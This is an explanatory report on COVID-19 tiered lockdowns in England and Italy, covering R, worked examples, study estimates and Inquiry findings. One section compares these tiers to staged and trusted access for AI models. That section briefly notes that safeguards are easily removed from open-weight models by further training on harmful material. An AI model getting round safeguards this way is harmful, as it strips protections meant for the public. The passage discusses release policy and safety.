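# COVID-19 lockdown levels as a template for graded AI restrictions, and whether partial restriction keeps its effect

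## What tiered restrictions are and what it means for their effect to last

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments ranked their restrictions on daily life in levels and moved up or down them as infections changed. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now restrict and widen access to their most powerful models in stages, and some researchers want formal levels for this too. Full restrictions are expensive in both fields, and the people under them soon want milder ones. If a full restriction works, does a partial one keep the benefit? How much of the benefit remains after a government or company relaxes the restriction?

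Simple arithmetic answers much of the question of whether partial restrictions keep their effect on a virus. It helps to know first what a tiered system consists of.

### The parts of a tiered system

A tier, or level, is one step in a ranked set of restrictions, with rules the authorities fix in advance. *The impact of COVID-19 restrictions on HIV prevention and treatment services* summarises the five levels South Africa used. Level 5 required people to stay home, allowed only essential services and banned travel between provinces. At level 4, farming, waste management and some other industries resumed, under a curfew from 8 pm to 5 am. At level 3, the curfew ended, and take-away restaurants, car factories and most shops reopened.

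The trigger is the measurement or judgement that moves a place to another tier. Austin, Texas, used one number, the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) calculated thresholds for the Austin area's four stages: 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red, the stay-at-home stage. The World Health Organization's *Considerations for implementing and adjusting public health and social measures* (2020) instead combined seven categories of transmission with three grades of health-system capacity to set a Situational Level from 0 to 4. A region with weak hospitals could therefore need strict measures at an infection rate that a better-equipped region could tolerate.

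The choice of trigger matters a good deal. Yang and colleagues reran their Austin simulation with thresholds modelled on France's, which are based on the share of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. The chance of running out of intensive care rose from 2.7% to 38%, because beds fill up late and so the strict stages began late.

Even a good trigger responds to infections that are already days old, because infected people take days to fall ill and more days to reach a hospital or a test. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases in Europe in early 2020 doubled about every three days, and that the effect of a new measure typically took at least nine days to show. Cases could therefore double three times, an eightfold increase, before anyone knew whether the measure had worked. In a model in *Effective pandemic policy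 design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two reduced both total cases, by 80%, and the average level of restriction, by 6.7%.

The step-down rule governs the move to a less restrictive tier. Governments put less work into this part. For *De-escalation strategies for non-pharmaceutical interventions following infectious disease outbreaks*, El Bcheraoui, Müller and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 1,700 documents and found 39 that gave any criteria for relaxing measures. Those 39 contained 52 different criteria, many of them vague. Several required a "consistent" fall in cases without giving a figure. Pandemic plans often specified when to tighten and left readers to assume that the same criteria applied in reverse for loosening. The researchers also found almost no evidence of what happened after restrictions ended, apart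 from a gradual rise in infections after schools reopened in Israel and an abrupt outbreak in Hong Kong. WHO advised lifting measures one step at a time where feasible, so that the effect of each would be visible, and reassessing them at least every two weeks. Given a nine-day delay, two weeks allows one early look at the result.

Finally, someone has to decide which level applies. WHO wanted this decision made by the lowest level of government able to assess the situation and act on it, and called its own levels only indicative. In Austin, a task force of scientists, health officials, hospitals and elected politicians built the system. Thresholds limit an authority's discretion but don't remove it, because the same authority can usually rewrite them.

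Yang and colleagues tested whether the middle tiers are worth having by simulating a system without them. A two-stage system protected Austin's intensive-care units about as well as the four-stage one, but the median simulation spent 65 days in the red stage instead of 14. This supports partial restriction, though it assumes that people comply, and it measures success by whether hospitals can cope, which is easier to achieve than ending the epidemic.

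### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. Epidemiologists count in generations. A generation is the average time between one infection and the infections it leads to. For the COVID-19 virus, this was roughly a week. *Intrinsic generation time of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* estimated it at 6.8 days, close to the estimates for earlier variants, using contact tracing in about 9,000 households in the Italian province of Reggio Emilia.

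Each generation of infection multiplies the number of new infections by R, so infections grow exponentially when R is above 1 and shrink exponentially when it is below 1. A small change in R near 1 can therefore determine whether an outbreak fills the hospitals or fades, which is why governments watched the number so closely. *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* describes R as a leading indicator, because it passes 1 long before cases or deaths reach critical levels. Pellis, Birrell and colleagues (2022) are more cautious in *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*. Statisticians have to infer R from delayed data using models, and a national figure averages over places where the epidemic may be moving in opposite directions.

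Pellis, Birrell and colleagues also separate two versions of R. The effective reproduction number reflects everything that currently slows the virus, including immunity. The control reproduction number reflects what the restrictions would achieve if nobody were immune. In this report, "R" means the effective number unless the text says otherwise. Yang and colleagues estimated the control number for Austin's stages at 2.29 in blue, the mildest stage, then 1.87, 1.45 and, in red, the stay-at-home stage, 1.02. Without some immunity, even the red stage would not quite have made infections fall. The middle stages slowed growth but needed much more immunity to reverse it.

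### A worked example

Suppose R is 1.3 and a region has 1,000 new infections in the current generation. The authorities can impose a mild measure that cuts R by 10% or a strict one that cuts it by 35%, and either will stay in force for five generations, or about five weeks. These cuts are realistic. Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021) estimated 10% for the strictest of England's three tiers and 35% for a lockdown like Northern Ireland's with schools closed, in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*.

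| Measure | R while in force | New infections in the fifth generation | Change from the start | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | about 3,700 | × 3.7 | none |
| 10% cut | 1.17 | about 2,200 | × 2.2 | 2.0 generations |
| 35% cut | 0.845 | about 430 | × 0.43 | 8.2 generations |

With the mild measure, there are 2,200 infections in the fifth generation instead of 3,700. That is still more than double the starting number, and a hospital manager would see cases rise throughout. To stop the rise, the cut has to reach 23%, which lowers the reproduction number from 1.3 to 1.

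The strict measure reduces infections from 1,000 to 430. When the region lifts it, R returns to 1.3, and infections climb back to 1,000 in about 3.2 generations, or roughly three weeks. About eight weeks after the measure began, the region has the same number of infections and the same R as at the start, so the lockdown only delayed the epidemic.

All of this ignores growing immunity and assumes that people behave exactly as before once the rules end, and neither simplification fully holds in real epidemics.

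The last column of the table follows from a formula. If a measure lasts D generations and cuts R by a fraction c, the delay is D × ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(R), where R is the value without the measure. The delay does not jump when a measure brings R below 1. The strict cut is three and a half times the size of the mild one and produces about four times the delay, so a partial restriction keeps something close to its proportional share. But infections must fall for wards to empty, contact tracers to catch up, or the virus to die out, and they fall only when R is below 1. A partial restriction that leaves R above 1 can therefore keep a fair share of the delay but lose these other benefits entirely.

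Waiting for data is less dangerous when infections grow slowly. At an R of 1.3, infections rise by about 40% during a nine-day wait, compared with the eightfold growth that Europe risked in March 2020.

### Temporary and lasting effects

The strict measure in the example had a temporary effect, meaning it reduced harm only while it was in force. A lasting effect is a reduction in harm that remains after the restriction is relaxed, because something else changed in the meantime.

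School closures in the 2009 influenza pandemic had a temporary effect. Many schools closed after their first infection, but Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021) explain in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* that nearly as many people were susceptible when the schools reopened as before. When the virus came back, the new epidemic was therefore likely to be nearly as large as the one the closure had interrupted. The closures did give schools time to prepare and to learn about the disease. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Social Distancing Interventions* reports the same pattern in a model of COVID-19, where early distancing delayed the epidemic but left almost as many people susceptible.

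Elimination is one way an effect can last, because even an R of 1.3 produces no new infections when nobody in the region carries the virus. WHO's Situational Level 0 describes this state as no known transmission for 28 days, with no restrictions on daily activities. Getting there quickly requires bringing R well below 1. At an R of 0.845, the 1,000 infections in the example take about 41 generations to fall to one, or about nine months. At 0.5 they take ten generations, a little under ten weeks. A measure that leaves R above 1 never achieves elimination. Even after elimination, the region is protected only as long as the authorities catch imported cases, because the population is still as susceptible as before.

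Immunity works differently, by lowering R itself. Pellis, Birrell and colleagues give the example of a virus that would have an R of 4 with no immunity and no controls. Restrictions halve that to 2. If half the population is then immune, R falls to 1, and a little more immunity makes the epidemic shrink. But if the restrictions end, infections grow again unless at least 75% of people are immune, so falling infections under a restriction are weak evidence about what will happen without it.

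People become immune through vaccination or through infection, which is the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. Di Lauro and colleagues show that a well-timed temporary measure can still permanently reduce the total number of infections, even without a vaccine. An epidemic left alone infects more people than it takes to bring R down to 1, because so many people are infectious at the peak that the virus keeps spreading as cases fall. A short, strong measure close to the peak prevents most of these extra infections, but the same measure imposed at the first sign of infection barely changes the total. The model assumes that recovered people stay immune forever, which was too optimistic for COVID-19.

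The remaining possibility is that people use the time to build defences. Di Lauro and colleagues mention masks, contact tracing, hospital capacity, treatments and vaccines. If any of these is coming, they advise acting early to delay as many infections as possible; otherwise, they advise holding the measure in reserve until it can do most good. In the worked example, suppose the region spent its five generations setting up contact tracing that cuts R by a quarter. After the same lockdown, R would be 0.975 instead of 1.3, and infections would continue to fall slowly from 430. Tracing takes staff and works badly when there are many infections, so a measure that reduces infections gives tracers a better start than one that only slows the rise.

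### Restrictions on access to AI

Authorities and companies restrict AI by limiting access to a model, and how far they can do so depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's parameters later but cannot take them back afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that websites distributing models can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can find another copy.

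The same division affects safeguards, the measures that stop a deployed model from helping with dangerous tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes two common safeguards: training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and using automated classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity. The developer of a hosted model can tighten either at any time. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, for example by training the model a little more on harmful material. A developer that publishes weights too soon can't reimpose restrictions on them the way a government can reimpose a lockdown it lifted too soon.

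The idea of a middle ground between keeping a model secret and publishing it is several years old. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should let people use a model without handing it over, usually through a cloud service, so that the developer could limit its use and later withdraw any capability that proved unsafe. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, then set out six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. One was gradual release, which OpenAI had used in 2019 when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

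Staged release here means giving a model to a few users first and to more users later. Bengio and colleagues see its value in finding faults before the model is widely available. Trusted access means giving a more capable or less restricted model to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI began such a programme for computer security in February 2026, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced further tiers in April. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests for legitimate security work. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. Users can also lose this access. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members who did not secure their accounts with a physical passkey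 would return to the standard level from September 2026.

In that programme the company itself is the authority, though some current proposals, including *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), would put public regulators in charge of the tiers. In either case, trusted access gives approved users a head start, a period when they have a capability that others lack. Like the weeks gained by the lockdown in the worked example, the head start's value depends on how people use it. If defenders find a flaw in a widely used program during that time and the program's users install the fix, attackers who get the same model later cannot use that flaw against those users.

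## England: three tiers in 2020 and a stepwise reopening in 2021

England tried partial restrictions twice in 2020. Infections had been rising since late summer when the government introduced three tiers on 14 October. Three weeks later, it replaced them with a national lockdown. It brought the tiers back in December and replaced them with another lockdown on 6 January 2021. The government then reopened the country in steps while people were getting vaccinated.

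### How the tiers worked

In tier 1, people could meet in groups of up to six (the "rule of six"), and pubs and restaurants had to close at 10 pm. Tier 2 added a ban on mixing with other households indoors and advice against unnecessary journeys. In October, tier 3 also banned meeting other households in private gardens and allowed pubs and restaurants to open only if they served a "substantial meal" (Zhang, Owen and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating the impacts of tiered restrictions introduced in England*).

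Tier 1 was the default, and the government could move an area up if infections rose. About 3.1 million people, all in the North West, went into tier 3 at the start, and 25 million went into tier 2. Beforehand, the tier 3 areas had about 720 weekly infections per 100,000 people, compared with about 310 in the tier 2 areas. Over the next few weeks, the government moved 22% of the tier 2 neighbourhoods up to tier 3.

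Austin moved between stages when hospital admissions crossed a fixed number. In England, ministers looked at the level and trend of cases in each local authority and then negotiated with local leaders. Government minutes from October 2020, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), record that leaders in Lancashire had broadly accepted tier 3 but worried about local businesses, since the region had hardly been out of restrictions. They also record that leaders in Greater Manchester wanted more money for workers who would lose pay, and argued that only a national lockdown would work. Davies and colleagues' model forecast that autumn's hospital admissions and deaths well, but they misjudged the level of restrictions in two regions, which they attributed to the difficulty of predicting political decisions.

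### Estimating the effect from people's movements

Hospital admissions and deaths lag weeks behind infections, so three weeks of tiers left little direct evidence of their effect. Davies and colleagues looked at behaviour instead. Google publishes anonymous data on how much smartphone users move around, and a survey called CoMix had been asking people in the UK since March 2020 how many others they met each day. The researchers worked out how contacts had changed with movement, so they could use movement data from tier 2 and tier 3 areas to estimate how far contacts, and therefore R, had fallen.

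They estimated that tier 2 cut R by 2% and tier 3 by 10% (likely range 6% to 14%). They used movement data from Wales, which had a short lockdown in October, to estimate that similar rules in England would cut R by 32% with schools open and 44% with schools closed. They put these estimates into a model of transmission between age groups, which they had fitted to hospital, death, antibody and swab-test data from England's seven health service regions. The table gives their projections for October 2020 to March 2021.

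| Scenario | Hospital admissions | Deaths | Peak intensive-care use, compared with spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiers or lockdown | 280,000 | 58,500 | 168% |
| Tiers only | 238,000 | 48,600 | 131% |
| Tiers and a four-week Wales-type lockdown, schools open | 186,000 | 36,800 | 90% |
| The same lockdown, schools closed | 157,000 | 30,300 | 87% |

The tiers alone prevent 9,900 deaths in this model, and a lockdown with schools open prevents another 11,800. Tiers therefore provide almost half of the combined benefit, a large share for measures that cut R by 2% or 10%. One reason is that a small cut in R compounds with each generation of infections, and in the tiers-only scenario the average person spends more than 11 weeks in tier 2 and four weeks in tier 3. Modelled R also stays close to 1 in every region through the winter, and small changes matter most near that value. Even the scenario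 without tiers assumes that people meet fewer others than before the pandemic and that some are already immune.

Intensive-care use peaks 31% above its spring 2020 level with tiers alone, but 10% below it with the lockdown. The average person spends four weeks in lockdown, but this cuts their time in tier 3 from four weeks to half a week and in tier 2 from 11 weeks to nine. Yang and colleagues found the reverse in Austin, where milder stages reduced the time spent in the strictest one. The two results are compatible, because a place can use mild measures early to avoid a lockdown, or use a lockdown to avoid months of milder measures.

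In the model, R falls gradually over the winter under tiers alone and ends up lower than it would after a lockdown. It is lower because more people catch the virus and become immune, not because the tiers succeed. A lockdown would have prevented or postponed those extra infections.

For the same reason, Davies and colleagues expected the lockdown's effect to be "strong but temporary". In their model, R rises above 1 again in most regions when the lockdown ends, because too few people are immune, but stays below 1 in the North West, where many had already had the virus. They did not expect a large national surge as long as the tiers came back afterwards. In their main scenario, the lockdown reduces admissions over the six months by 21%, but the reduction is only 9% if immunity fades and people mix more in winter, because infections then rebound faster.

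### The same rules with a smaller effect

England's lockdown began on 5 November and lasted four weeks. Its rules resembled those in Wales, with schools open, so Davies and colleagues had expected R to fall by about 32%. After checking movement data at the end of the month, they estimated a fall of only 22% (likely range 15% to 29%). That was no more than they had estimated for rules like Northern Ireland's with schools open, even though Northern Ireland had let non-essential shops trade and groups of up to ten people from two households mix.

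The difference between a 32% and a 22% cut in R compounds with each generation of infection. If R was 1.1 before the lockdown, then over four weeks, or roughly four generations, a 32% cut brings new infections down to about 31% of their starting level, whereas a 22% cut brings them down to about 54%. People in England had changed their behaviour less than people in Wales under similar rules. A tier's rank therefore doesn't determine its effect, and an estimate from one country may not hold in a neighbouring one.

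The projection of 36,800 deaths was therefore too low even for the conditions the model assumed. Davies and colleagues also made their projections before the more transmissible Alpha variant was known, so the projections are more useful for comparing policies than for describing the winter that followed.

### Estimates from infections and hospital admissions

Laydon, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, estimated weekly R for 310 local authorities from cases, deaths and antibody surveys. They separated the effect of the tiers from nationwide changes, such as people becoming more careful as the news got worse. This mattered because transmission had started to decline in late September, before the tiers existed. The average R across local authorities fell from 1.3 on the day before the tiers began to 1.1 two weeks later, but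 the tiers caused only part of that fall.

They found no additional effect from tier 1, a 6% cut from tier 2 and a 23% cut from tier 3. The rule of six had applied across England since 14 September, so moving into tier 1 a month later changed little. The tier 1 result therefore does not show that limiting groups to six people is useless.

These cuts are two to three times as large as those of Davies and colleagues, and the two methods can err in different directions. Movement data cannot show whether the contacts people gave up were especially risky. If an evening in a crowded pub spreads the virus more than a trip to the supermarket, the movement method will underestimate the effect of a tier that shuts pubs. The estimates of Laydon and colleagues depend on how they defined a tier. Three weeks of data were too few, so they went back to 1 July and assigned each area the tier that its local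 rules most resembled. But rules varied within each tier. In 30 local authorities, tier 1 included restrictions that belonged to tier 2 elsewhere, such as a ban on indoor mixing, and only six authorities closed gyms in tier 3. The researchers had to ignore these exceptions, and they could not tell which rules in a tier accounted for its effect. They describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

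Zhang, Owen and colleagues compared the tiers more directly, using the neighbourhoods of about 8,000 people into which England is divided for statistical purposes. They built a comparison group, called a synthetic control, from neighbourhoods in tier 2, weighted so that the group matched the tier 3 neighbourhoods on past infections, poverty, age, ethnicity and several other measures. Because the groups were matched, the difference in tiers is the most likely cause of any later difference in infections. In the four weeks after tier 3 began in October, infections were 14% lower in the tier 3 areas than in the comparison group. In December the difference was 20%.

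A lower R takes several generations to show fully in case numbers, so a 14% cut in infections does not mean a 14% cut in R. The figures from Davies and colleagues imply that R would be about 8% lower in tier 3 than in tier 2, and those from Laydon and colleagues imply about 18% lower. If R is near 1 and a new rule takes a week to affect cases, an 8% difference should reduce total cases over four weeks by about 12%, and an 18% difference by about 24%. The October result is closer to the lower estimate, but it is probably a little too small because the comparison group included the 22% of tier 2 neighbourhoods that later moved up to tier 3.

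Travel between areas could bias the comparison the other way. People from tier 3 areas may have gone to nearby places with looser rules and taken infections with them, which would raise infections there and make tier 3 look more effective than it was. When Zhang, Owen and colleagues left out tier 2 neighbourhoods within 20 km of a tier 3 area, the estimated effects shrank and became statistically uncertain, though that change could also have been chance.

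### Tier 3 in December and the Alpha variant

The government made the tiers stricter when it brought them back in December. Pubs and restaurants in tier 3 could sell only takeaway food, and those in tier 2 had to serve substantial meals to open at all. According to minutes from before the change, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), perhaps one person in 85 had the virus, compared with one in 1,000 in the summer. Ministers hoped that tough tiers, mass testing and the first vaccines would get the country through to spring without a third lockdown. Some areas would leave the November lockdown in a higher tier than they had been in before it.

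*Impact of tiered restrictions in December 2020 on COVID-19 hospitalisations in England* (Zhang, Hungerford and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on hospital admissions to test whether tier 3 reduced serious illness as well as infections. It compared 23 million people in tier 3 with a synthetic control drawn from 29 million in tier 2. It excluded Liverpool and other places with a lot of mass testing, since testing also reduces admissions. Between 20 December and 21 February, the tier 3 areas had 17% fewer admissions than they would have had in tier 2, a reduction of about 8,200. Poorer and richer neighbourhoods benefited about equally.

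Admissions still rose in both groups until mid-January. Tier 3 slowed the rise, and the January lockdown reversed it. The gap between the groups lasted until early February, a month after the lockdown had put everyone under the same rules, and then disappeared. It lasted that long partly because of the delay between infection and hospital admission, and partly because the tier 3 areas entered the lockdown with fewer infected people. The 8,200 people who stayed out of hospital still benefited, even though the gap later closed. Because a stricter measure followed tier 3, the comparison cannot show what would have happened if the government had relaxed tier 3 instead.

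Alpha complicates the December results because R was higher where the variant was common, whatever the rules, and it was more common in tier 2 areas. Before the tiers began, about 43% of positive tests in tier 2 areas had Alpha's signature, against 23% in tier 3 areas. An unadjusted comparison would have overstated the effect of tier 3, so both Zhang studies matched the groups on Alpha's share of cases. They also checked whether tier 3 worked less well against Alpha. In their estimates, tier 3 reduced infections more where Alpha was common (27% against 13%) but reduced hospital admissions slightly less (13% against 17%). Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that Alpha changed the percentage by which tier 3 reduced harm.

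With the new variant, the same percentage cut in R could achieve less, so rules that would have contained the autumn epidemic in most places could not be relied on in December. Laydon and colleagues estimated that if every local authority had been in tier 3 when the November lockdown began, R would have been below 1 in 93% of them, compared with the actual 29%. Where R is 1.1, a cut of about 9% is enough to stop growth, so even the 10% cut estimated by Davies and colleagues would be just sufficient. If a new variant raises R from 1.1 to 1.5, a tier that cuts R by 23% leaves it at about 1.16, and infections keep growing.

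### The Covid-19 Inquiry's verdict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged the October tiers more harshly. In her statement on its *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said the tier system and the rule of six "were unlikely to be effective", and called the repetition of earlier failings inexcusable. The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that the government imposed weak restrictions in England despite warnings, and that the virus continued to spread rapidly. It adds that the patchwork of local rules made it hard for people to know which applied to them.

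Matt Hancock, health secretary in 2020, also had doubts. Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, read part of Hancock's witness statement to the Inquiry. openDemocracy's *Matt Hancock knew Covid tier system would not work* reports that Hancock wrote he had been "in despair" over the announcement. This is one minister's later testimony, and the Inquiry did not adopt it as a finding in its summary.

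The verdict fits the estimates if "effective" means strong enough to stop infections growing. Tier 1 added nothing and tier 2 little, and together they covered most of England. Tier 3 reduced infections and could have stopped their growth in many places, but at first it applied to only about one person in 18. The government's sparing use of tier 3 was as much a weakness as the tier's rules. Scotland's experience supports this reading. The Inquiry found that introducing strict local measures quickly slowed the rise in cases there that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown.

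The Inquiry thinks England should have had a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown fixed in advance, in late September or early October. SAGE, the government's scientific advisers, had recommended one, but Prime Minister Boris Johnson repeatedly rejected the advice, according to the Inquiry's account in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The Inquiry judges that a circuit breaker could have made the November lockdown shorter and milder, or possibly unnecessary.

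The model of Davies and colleagues only partly supports this. They simulated starting their four-week lockdown up to four weeks before 5 November. Earlier starts saved more lives up to the end of January but led to more deaths by the end of March, because infections had longer to rebound. However, the model included only one lockdown and no vaccine. The UK started vaccinating in December 2020, so delaying infections until people had been vaccinated was worth more than the model assumed. Davies and colleagues themselves noted that the prospect of a vaccine strengthened the case for acting promptly.

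### Reopening in steps

In January 2021, the government closed schools and non-essential shops and told people to stay at home. It lifted this lockdown in steps from March. Eales, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown*, tracked infections throughout with the REACT-1 survey. About once a month, they sent swab tests to a random sample of people and received between 98,000 and 168,000 back each time. Ordinary case counts depend on who decides to get tested. A random sample largely avoids this, although the share of people who agreed to take part fell from 22% to 12% over the period.

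On 6 January 2021, 1.54% of people in England had the virus. The figure stayed level until mid-January, then fell to 0.09% by 13 May. It rose again to about 0.75% by 12 July.

Eales and colleagues estimated R for the period after each change in the rules. They assumed that R stayed constant between rule changes and shifted abruptly a fixed number of days after each one. They estimated from the data that this delay was eight days.

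| Step | Date in 2021 | Main change | R afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 6 January | Schools and non-essential shops close; people must stay at home | 0.76 |
| 1a | 8 March | Schools reopen; two people from different households can meet outdoors | 1.39 |
| 1b | 29 March | Six people or two households can meet outdoors; the stay-at-home rule ends | 0.39 |
| 2 | 12 April | Non-essential shops and outdoor hospitality reopen | 1.07 |
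| 3 | 17 May | Indoor hospitality and cinemas reopen | 1.28 |

The government had planned to remove nearly all the remaining restrictions on 21 June. Because infections were rising, it postponed this to 19 July.

Letting more people meet outdoors did not cause the fall in R from 1.39 to 0.39 that the table shows after step 1b. That step came just before the Easter holidays, when most schools closed for two weeks and many workplaces for a long weekend. The rise from 0.39 to 1.07 after step 2 likewise reflects both the reopening of shops and the end of the holidays. Steps 1b and 2 were only two weeks apart. With a delay of eight days, the government had less than a week to see the effect of step 1b before it took step 2, and that week fell in a school holiday.

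The two extreme values probably overstate the swing in March and April. Converted back into daily growth, an R of 1.39 for three weeks roughly triples infections, and an R of 0.39 for the next 16 days cuts them by about 86%. Together, they roughly halve infections in 37 days, as would a steady R of about 0.87. Eales and colleagues also fitted a smoother curve to the same data, which showed a temporary rise in R in March, but they suggest that something else may have inflated the estimate before Easter. The average over the two periods is more reliable than either value alone, and it means that reopening schools and letting people meet outdoors did not stop infections from falling over those five weeks.

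Schools still mattered, since growth in March sped up among people aged 5 to 34 and hardly changed among those over 35, as one would expect if schools and colleges were the cause. But the 82% rise in R after step 1a is larger than most other studies have found for school reopening. Households could also mix a little more from that day, and people may have been getting tired of the lockdown.

### Vaccination and Delta

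By step 3, two further changes were affecting R. Vaccination was lowering it by making people less likely to catch and pass on the virus. The Delta variant was raising it, because Delta spreads much more easily than Alpha, which it was replacing.

Eales and colleagues added two adjustments to their model to separate the effects of vaccination and Delta from those of the easing. One reduced the growth of infections according to the share of people who had received one or two doses, allowing two or three weeks for a dose to take effect. The other increased growth according to Delta's share of cases. They could then estimate an "intrinsic" R, which is what R would have been with Alpha alone and no vaccines.

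Before step 2, the adjustments made almost no difference. At step 3, the intrinsic R rose by 49%, compared with an observed rise of 20%. Opening indoor pubs, restaurants and cinemas therefore seems to have increased transmission considerably more than the raw numbers show, because vaccination hid part of the increase even though Delta was raising R. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a likely range of 2% to 75%. Delta spread during the same weeks as the reopening, so a model of national data has little information with which to separate their effects.

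Other details suggest that the adjustment is incomplete. The intrinsic R after step 3 was about the same as R just after schools reopened in March, even though far more was open after step 3. Warmer weather, growing immunity from infection or the inflated March estimate could explain this. The model also weights every vaccinated person equally, although older people, who tend to spread the virus less, were vaccinated first.

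In London, rules alone did not determine the trend in infections. R there reached 1.56 in mid-June, the highest in the country, then fell to an estimated 0.88 by 12 July with no new restrictions. The range around the July estimate includes 1, so infections may have been falling or only levelling off.

### Why rising infections did not cancel the benefit

From mid-May to 12 July, infections in England grew about eightfold. Despite this growth, there are two reasons to think the reopening did not undo what the lockdown had achieved.

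One factor is the starting point, because growth multiplies the existing level of infection and a lower level in May therefore meant a lower level in July. If the lockdown had cut infections only to 0.9% of the population instead of 0.09%, the same eightfold growth would have left about 7.5% infected at once by mid-July, ignoring the immunity from so many infections. In fact, six months after the January peak, infections were still at half its level.

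The other is that an infection in July was less dangerous, on average, than one in January, because by then vaccines protected many of those most at risk. Infections had also shifted towards younger people. Among people aged 55 and over, who are much more likely to need hospital care, prevalence on 12 July was 0.34%, about a third of its January level. Among those aged 5 to 17 it was 1.33%, more than half its January level. Eales and colleagues counted infections, not hospital admissions or deaths, so their survey can support this argument only indirectly.

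The lockdown's effect on R was temporary, and R rose from 0.76 to 1.28 as the rules were lifted. The lasting effect came from the vaccines, and the lockdown contributed by postponing infections until people were vaccinated. The Inquiry credits all four UK governments with understanding this by 2021, when they delayed planned relaxations so that more people could be vaccinated first.

The Inquiry also describes how much they were relying on the vaccines. The Omicron variant, which arrived at the end of 2021, was milder than earlier variants but spread so widely that the UK still had over 30,000 COVID-19 deaths from that November to the following June. The Inquiry concludes that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines had been less effective.

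## Italy: coloured zones and whether compliance lasted

Italy introduced three coloured zones on 6 November 2020 and was still using them the following May. That was long enough to tell whether behaviour under a given level of restriction changes over time, whereas England's October tiers lasted only three weeks. Every Italian region also spent time in all three colours.

### How regions changed colour

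The zones added to national restrictions introduced during October, when the government made masks compulsory outdoors, closed gyms, cinemas and theatres, stopped restaurants serving after 6 pm and moved most high-school teaching online. The yellow zone added a curfew from 10 pm to 5 am, closed shopping malls at weekends and halved the capacity of public transport. In the orange zone, bars and restaurants could sell only takeaway food, and people needed a reason such as work or health to leave their municipality. In the red zone, they needed such a reason to leave home, and non-essential shops closed. Primary schools stayed open in every zone.

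Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte argued that a single national measure would have been too weak where the risk was greatest and unreasonable elsewhere, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Italy* (2020). Lombardy, Piedmont, Calabria and the Aosta Valley started in the red zone, Apulia and Sicily in orange, and the rest of the country in yellow.

The health ministry chose the colours using 21 indicators. *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities* (Manica, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021) sorts these into measures of transmission, of the burden on older people and hospitals, and of how well a region's monitoring was working. The monitoring indicators were presumably meant to stop a region that had lost track of its infections from looking safe on its case count alone. *Impact of tiered measures on social contact and mixing patterns* (Tizzani, De Gaetano and colleagues, 2023) gives simpler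 criteria, in which red meant more than 250 new cases a week per 100,000 people, with at least 40% of hospital beds and 30% of intensive-care beds occupied.

The Local reported that the ministry had to review the colours at least weekly, but that a red region had to stay red for at least 15 days before the government would consider relaxing the rules. Restrictions could so be tightened faster than they could be relaxed. The Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19, Minister of Health signs new Ordinance* (2020) records that five more regions went into orange and one into red five days after the system began. On 20 November, the minister kept the four original red regions in red despite a slight improvement in their figures, and Abruzzo's governor chose to make his region red, according to FIRSTonline (2020). The Italian Ministry of Health's *Minister Speranza signs three new Ordinances* (2020)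 shows regions coming down one colour at a time on 6 December, when three regions and the province of Bolzano went from red to orange and five regions went from orange to yellow.

Italy reviewed the zones frequently, but each assessment used estimates of R that were 14 days old. The first set of colours used figures from 19 to 25 October.

### What each colour achieved

Manica and colleagues estimated R in Italy's 107 provinces from the dates patients' symptoms began. They compared the week before the zones started with the week of 19 to 25 November, by which time the rules should have had most of their effect. They grouped provinces by the strictest colour each had reached and used Google's data to measure how much people moved around.

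| | Yellow | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to shops, restaurants and leisure venues, compared with early 2020 | −30% | −47% | −55% |
| Time spent at home, compared with early 2020 | +11% | +15% | +17% |
| Cut in R | 13–19% | 27–38% | 36–45% |
| R in late November | 0.95–1.02 | 0.80–0.93 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Provinces with R below 1 | 10 of 20 | 33 of 41 | 42 of 46 |
| Hospital admissions avoided, 6–25 November | 16% | 37% | 41% |

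The ranges come from different versions of the statistical model. In a further version that used whole regions instead of provinces, the estimated reduction in yellow zones was only 7%, with wide uncertainty.

Orange and red zones brought R clearly below 1 on average. Yellow zones held R at about 1, which stops infections from growing but does not reduce them, and half of the yellow provinces did not get below 1. Orange restrictions lowered R by at least three quarters as much as red ones, while most shops stayed open and people could move freely within their own municipality during the day.

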